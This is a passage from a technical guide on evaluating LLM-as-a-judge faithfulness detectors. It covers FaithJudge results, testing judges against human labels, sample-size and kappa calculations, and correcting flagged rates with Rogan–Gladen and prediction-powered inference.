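| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |

Five of the six judges gained between 9 and 15 points. Llama-3.1 8B gained nothing, although Qwen-2.5 7B, a model of similar size, gained 14. A small model may be unable to use nine annotated summaries, but size alone doesn't determine whether it can.

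Adding more examples raised recall considerably and slightly increased false positives. Two summaries of the same article often cover the same facts, so an annotation on one may point the judge to a mistake that the other repeats. The examples may also teach the judge how the annotators apply the criterion. The test does not separate these two effects, and only the second would help if the examples came from other articles.

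Tamber and colleagues also compared FaithJudge with the general FACTS JSON prompt across three tasks, using o3-mini as the judge for both. Here they counted benign and questionable FaithBench summaries as unfaithful, so the FaithBench scores are lower than in the previous table.

| Task | FACTS JSON | FaithJudge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text writing (RAGTruth) | 75.1% | 85.1% | 10.0 points |
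| Question answering (RAGTruth) | 81.6% | 85.4% | 3.8 points |
| Summaries (RAGTruth) | 80.3% | 84.9% | 4.6 points |
| Summaries (FaithBench) | 65.2% | 77.6% | 12.4 points |

The examples helped most where the general prompt did worst. They may help with data-to-text writing because readers can disagree about what a blank or "false" entry in a record supports, and annotated cases can settle such questions. The RAGTruth figures exclude sources with no errors in any response, so they do not show how the method performs on sources that models handle easily.

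FaithJudge also ranked models more reliably than the small trained detector behind Vectara's original leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, FaithJudge reversed the order given by human labels in 6, and the detector reversed it in 16.

This method requires people to label several outputs for every source. A benchmark with a fixed set of documents needs this labeling only once, and the same labels can help to assess any number of new models. The labeling is much harder to justify for a service whose users upload their own documents. Someone would have to produce and label several summaries of each document before the judge could check the one the user asked for, and in that time a person could have checked that summary directly.

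## Testing a judge against human labels and correcting its rates

Human labels go further as a test than as examples in a prompt, because a few hundred of them can show how well a judge works on thousands of outputs. Published error rates are no substitute, since they vary with the writer, the task and the prompt. A sound test takes five steps:

1. Draw outputs at random from the system that the judge will check, and save the exact source of each.
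2. Have two people label every output independently, under the same written criterion as the judge and without seeing its verdicts. They then settle their disagreements.
3. Divide the labelled outputs into a tuning part and a test part, keeping all outputs from one document together.
4. Use only the tuning part to adjust the prompt and choose the judge.
5. Run the chosen judge on the test part once, and report recall, false-positive rate and precision, each with an interval.

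Suppose the test part has 60 unfaithful and 240 faithful outputs, and the judge flags 51 of the unfaithful ones and 24 of the faithful ones. Its recall is 85% (95% interval 74% to 92%), its false-positive rate is 10% (7% to 14%), and its precision is 68% (57% to 77%). These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better on small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula. The precision applies only where a fifth of outputs are unfaithful. For any other share, the precision formula can be used to recalculate it from the same recall and false-positive rate.

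It helps to decide beforehand how accurate the judge has to be. *Averaging Bias* calculated the highest error rate per sentence at which its conclusions would still hold, 17.5% on one collection and 32.2% on another. One annotator then labelled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts or the existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with the annotator on as many as 28.6% of sentences, but that was on the collection with the 32.2% limit, so even this weak judge was accurate enough to support the conclusions.

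### How many items to label

Recall depends only on the unfaithful items, so their number determines how precisely a test can measure it. For a recall of r and an interval of plus or minus h, the number needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / h²

With r = 0.8 and h = 0.1, that is about 61 unfaithful items. Finding them can require labelling far more than 61 answers. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts errors in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's in RAGTruth's question-answering task. The table shows Wilson intervals for a judge that catches 80% of the unfaithful items, and how many random answers people would have to label to find that many unfaithful items.

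| Unfaithful items | 95% interval for recall | GPT-4 answers to label | Llama-2-7B answers to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 227 | 20 |
| 25 | 61% to 91% | 568 | 49 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,136 | 98 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 2,273 | 195 |

Ten unfaithful items are almost useless, because the interval is wide enough to fit both a judge that guesses at random and an excellent one. Fifty are enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two decent ones. At two minutes per answer and $25 an hour, having two people each label all 1,136 answers would cost about $1,900.

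Running a draft judge first and labeling more of the outputs it flags takes less labeling. Kochelka and colleagues ran an early version of their judge and drew texts from its low, middle and high scores, because most outputs from capable models would otherwise have received the top score. But a sample like this needs weighting. Suppose a draft judge flags 300 of 2,000 answers, and people label 150 of the flagged answers and 150 of the other 1,700. They find 60 unfaithful answers in the first group and 3 in the second.

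| | Labelled | Found unfaithful | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 60 | 2 answers | 120 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 3 | 11.3 answers | 34 |

Recall is about 120/154, or 78%. Without the weights, it would look like 60/63, or 95%. The estimate depends heavily on the three missed errors. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 150 runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, which puts recall between about 55% and 91%. Extra labels on the unflagged answers would narrow this range most.

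### When the human labels are wrong

The human labels need testing too. In a pilot for *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for RAG, three annotators labelled the sentences of ten answers and agreed poorly. After the researchers cut the number of error types, agreement was still only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected score similar to kappa. They studied the disagreements and wrote a step-by-step labelling procedure, and agreement then rose to 0.81. That figure is for broad labels, so part of the rise may come from having fewer categories. Even so, a pilot of ten answers takes little work and can reveal an unclear criterion before people label hundreds.

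Two annotators can agree on a wrong label. On the long texts of TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. If two such annotators made independent errors on a yes-or-no label, a label they agreed on would be right 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or about 92% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because both annotators can overlook the same sentence in a long document, so their errors aren't independent.

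When annotators miss errors, a judge looks worse than it is. For example, if 100 of 1,000 responses are unfaithful, a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% raises 135 flags, of which 90 are correct. If the annotators overlook 20 of the 100 unfaithful responses and the judge flags 18 of those 20, these 18 correct flags count as false positives. Measured precision is then 72/135, or 53%, when the true figure is 67%.

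Benchmark labels can be wrong. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* describes a refined annotation of RAGTruth that differs from the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no error. But 39% of the added marks are for unsupported generalisations and 18% for inferences stated as fact, so some of the changes may reflect a stricter criterion rather than an oversight. Tamber and colleagues also noticed wrong labels in FaithBench, which may account for some of FaithJudge's apparent errors.

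Rechecking only the items where the judge and the human label disagree introduces bias, because any label that changes moves towards the judge's verdict and errors that the judge and the annotators share stay hidden. A fairer review also includes some items on which they agree, and hides the judge's verdict from the reviewer.

### Why the test part must stay unseen

When a developer compares prompts on the same items, the winner is chosen partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tests seven prompts, each with a true recall of 70%, on 62 unfaithful items. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the seven would score about 78% on average. Prompts for the same judge tend to fail on the same items, which usually makes the inflation smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

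Kochelka and colleagues kept their second sample for this reason. They adjusted the judge's prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores fitted people's scores for the first 540 texts better, and labelled the other 108 only once the prompt was final. The formula for the quadratic-weighted kappa they reported is:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of texts that one labeller scores i and the other scores j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Scores of 4 and 5 get a disagreement weight of 1, and scores of 1 and 5 get a weight of 16. Linear weighting uses |i − j| instead, which makes these weights 1 and 4.

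Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes small, consistent errors only lightly. Suppose people give five texts a 5 and another five a 1, while a judge gives the first group a 4 and the second a 1. The average squared difference is 0.5, compared with 6.5 expected by chance, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/6.5, or 0.92. Ordinary kappa is only 0.33, because the judge never matches a top score.

Kimi K3's kappa was 0.712 on the tuning sample and 0.711 on the new one. DeepSeek's fell from 0.555 to 0.350, which the researchers attribute to the prompt being overfitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on the 540 tuning texts. With only 108 texts in the new sample, some movement is due to chance, but DeepSeek's drop was about four times as large as the 0.05 rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's kappa at low reasoning. Someone reporting only the tuning result would have called DeepSeek a mediocre judge instead of a poor one.

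Each text in the new sample has only one final label, with no second independent label, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the annotators.

### Close averages can hide disagreement

A judge can match people's average score while disagreeing with them about many individual texts. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that uses a set of policy documents to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored 39 of its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning how well the documents supported each answer.

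| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score from people | 1.632 |
| Average score from GPT-5.4 | 1.667 |
| Answers with the same score | 28 of 39 |
| Linear-weighted kappa, GPT-5.4 and people | 0.400 |
| Linear-weighted kappa, one person and another | 0.87 |

The averages differ by only 0.035 because GPT-5.4 was too generous on some answers and too harsh on others, and these errors nearly cancelled out. Kappa also depends on the mix of scores. Because most answers earned a 2, two labellers would often agree by chance, and each disagreement lowers kappa more than it would if the scores were evenly spread. But the human raters scored the same mix of answers and agreed far more often.

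Errors that cancel do little harm to a monthly average, but 11 wrong scores out of 39 are a serious problem if the judge is used to block bad answers. The errors also may not cancel for the next system. When Farinas and colleagues switched from a compressed version of the chatbot's model to a full-precision one, the average correctness score that people gave rose by 0.194, but GPT-5.4's rose by only about 0.04.

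### Does the judge disagree as people do?

People disagree with each other, so a kappa of 1 is an unreasonable target. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, instead ask whether a judge would stand out in a group of human annotators. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, and 54 models did the same task. The test has two stages. The judge's scores must first correlate with the people's average at 0.80 or more. This alone would pass a judge that always scores too low, because correlation ignores constant differences. The second stage therefore uses kappa:

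z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

where κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three people, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between pairs of people. A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent".

Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first stage and 27 passed both. Of those 27, 23 were classed as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. GPT-4o passed on correlation (0.818) but failed on kappa: its kappa was 0.728, compared with 0.801 between people.

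The weak point is σ, which comes from only three numbers. If the three pairs of people have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge at 0.78 has a z of about −2.4 and fails. If the kappas are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the same judge has a z of about −0.2 and passes. The human figures also change with the judge in the group, so z and kappa can rank judges differently. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than GPT-4o mini (0.730 against 0.709) but a worse z (−2.73 against −2.16).

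A super-consistent judge may avoid the slips that individuals make, or it may follow the majority and miss valid objections. The researchers say they can't tell which from their benchmark. The test also concerns reference answers, not faithfulness to a source. For a faithfulness judge, comparing kappas is a useful check on whether the remaining disagreement is unusual, but a developer still needs recall and the false-positive rate, because they can't tell from z which kind of error the judge makes.

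### Correcting a reported rate

Once a test has measured a judge's error rates, a developer can correct the share of outputs it flags. With p as the true share of unfaithful outputs, r as recall and f as the false-positive rate, as in the precision formula, the share it flags is

q = pr + (1 − p)f = f + p(r − f)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), but they write it for the share of correct outputs instead of the share of errors.

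The RAGTruth results from Liu and colleagues, in which 35% of the responses are unfaithful, show its effect.

| | gpt-6-sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Recall r | 94.1% | 68.5% |
| False-positive rate f | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Share flagged q | 51.8% | 26.2% |
| q − f | 23.0 points | 23.0 points |
| r − f | 65.3 points | 65.3 points |
| Corrected rate | 35% | 35% |

Without the correction, the estimated share of unfaithful responses would be about half with one judge and about a quarter with the other. The corrected rates agree exactly because the error rates were measured on the same responses that are being corrected. The corrected rates would be close, but not identical, on new responses.

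The formula also shows that a judge's reported rate is correct only when the true rate is f / (f + 1 − r), because its false alarms and misses then cancel. That rate is 83% for gpt-6-sol, so gpt-6-sol overstates the error rate in almost any realistic collection. For Perplexity Decider it is 9%. If 5% of responses were unfaithful, gpt-6-sol would report 32% and Perplexity Decider 6.5%.

### The interval around a corrected rate

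A corrected rate inherits the uncertainty of r and f. If the judge labels n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ unfaithful and m₀ faithful ones, the variance given by Lee, Zeng and colleagues is, in the notation used here,

Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. A weak judge also gives a wider interval because of the division by (r − f)². Halving r − f doubles the width. When errors are rare, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and p² is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Extra labels should then go mostly to faithful outputs, although measuring recall requires unfaithful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind, roughly estimating the error rates, and using those estimates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

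Prediction-powered inference measures the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on a random labelled sample, then subtracts it from the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses. Suppose gpt-6-sol flags 52% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. If it also flags 104 of 200 labelled responses and people flag 70 of those 200, the difference is 17 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 35%.

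A tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

p = h + λ(q − qₘ)

where h is the share people mark as unfaithful in the labelled sample, qₘ is the share the judge flags in that sample, and q is the share it flags elsewhere. With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the plain version. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the plain version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance achievable without further assumptions.

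The next table applies their formulas to the RAGTruth error rates, with 200 random human labels and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge. Each entry is the half-width of a 95% interval in percentage points.

| Method | gpt-6-sol, 35% unfaithful | Perplexity Decider, 35% unfaithful | gpt-6-sol, 5% unfaithful | Perplexity Decider, 5% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
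| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.4 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The formulas are rough when only 5% of responses are unfaithful, because a sample of 200 labels includes only about ten of them, but they are good enough to compare the methods. At this rate, with gpt-6-sol as the judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus 9.5 points, which is less precise than averaging the 200 labels and ignoring the judge's 10,000 verdicts. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge little weight (λ is about 0.14), so the judge improves its estimate only a little.

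Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when their correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. To meet it, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of output must be at least 85% accurate, and more accurate than that when errors are rare. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

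The one advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works if the share of unfaithful outputs changes after the labelling, as long as r and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference does not, because the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate depends on that share. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a developer with fresh random labels from the system being evaluated. A developer who has only an older labelled set, with a different share of unfaithful outputs, has to use Rogan–Gladen and assume that r and f have not changed.

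### When the correction misleads

A judge's error rates often differ between the two systems it compares. Perplexity Decider's recall on RAGTruth exceeded its false-positive rate by about 70 points on Llama 2 responses but only 8 on GPT responses. Suppose 5% of the GPT responses are unfaithful and the judge's false-positive rate on them is 3.2%, the same as for the whole collection. It would flag about 3.6% of them. Correcting that figure with the whole collection's error rates, where recall exceeds the false-positive rate by 65.3 points, gives (3.6 − 3.2)/65.3, or 0.6%. This is far below the true 5% because the judge misses most of the unfaithful GPT responses.

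A small change in the false-positive rate causes a similar error in the corrected rate. If gpt-6-sol's false-positive rate fell from 28.8% to 25% on a new system with 5% unfaithful outputs, correcting with the old error rates would give an unfaithful rate of about −0.5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a case where the correction makes a comparison worse. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but r − f was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

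| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled a lead for the wrong model, and the interval did not indicate the error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. The judge was assessing correctness rather than faithfulness, and it was unusually inaccurate on Gemma's answers. In mathematics, the judge was more accurate and the two models almost tied, but shared error rates again produced a lead for Qwen that looked certain, this time of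 8.9 points.

Fiedler recommends labelling some outputs from every system, reporting r, f and r − f for each with intervals, and making weaker claims when r − f is small or differs between systems. An interval for the difference between systems that includes zero is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they can safely share rates, as the mathematics result shows.

No correction removes errors in the human labels. In the earlier example where annotators overlooked 20 of 100 errors, the measured false-positive rate was 6.8% and the judge flagged 13.5% of responses. The corrected rate is 8%, the same rate the annotators found, but the true rate was 10%.

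### Setting bounds on a poor judge

With few labels, the estimates of r and f can be far off, which can make the corrected rate far off too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, r and f together instead of measuring r and f first and then using them to correct the rate. The method chooses the three values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping r and f within limits set by the labelled sample.

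The limits are 75% credible intervals. If a judge flags 16 of 20 unfaithful items, the method keeps the judge's estimated recall between roughly 67% and 87%. If it flags 160 of 200, the limits tighten to about 76% and 83%. These limits stop the large set of unlabelled outputs from moving r and f towards implausible values.

The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so using up to about 10% and 40% more labels would give the same reductions. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce.

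The drawback is that the estimate is biased if the true r or f lies outside the limits, and adding more unlabelled outputs won't correct it. Shen and colleagues show that, when r and f are fixed values, small errors of equal size in r and f produce biases in the ratio p : (1 − p). When 5% of outputs are unfaithful, an error in the false-positive rate therefore shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in recall. Their theory covers only fixed values, so the evidence for using intervals comes from the experiments, none of which concern faithfulness.

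### What to recheck after a change

Human labels describe the outputs, not the judge, so they remain valid when the judge changes. Other changes require new ones.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge version, reasoning setting or prompt | Rerun the judge on all the labelled items |
| New writing model, or a new way of running it | Label a sample of its outputs and measure r and f again |
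| New kind of document, or a new retrieval system | Label a sample with the new sources |
| New criterion | Relabel the items, then rerun the judge |
| Many rounds of choosing prompts on the same test part | Move it to the tuning part and label a new one |

Small edits to a prompt are worth testing too. Kochelka and colleagues added one line telling the judge whether the input facts were true, swapped or invented. This changed 23.5% of DeepSeek's scores and lowered its kappa from 0.592 to 0.499, but it barely affected Kimi K3. They also ran the unchanged prompt twice to see how much the scores varied without an edit. About 11% of DeepSeek's scores and 9% of Kimi's differed between the two runs, so a change of that size after an update may be random variation.

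For yes-or-no verdicts, the useful comparison is between the number of items that only the new version of the judge gets right and the number that only the old version gets right. If an update fixes 12 verdicts and breaks 5, it may not be an improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

Tracking the share of flagged outputs between tests takes little work and can warn of a change, but it can't replace new labels. The share depends on p, r and f together, so it can stay level while the writing model makes subtler errors and the judge misses more of them. Labelling a few dozen flagged and unflagged outputs at regular intervals would reveal a large shift of this kind.
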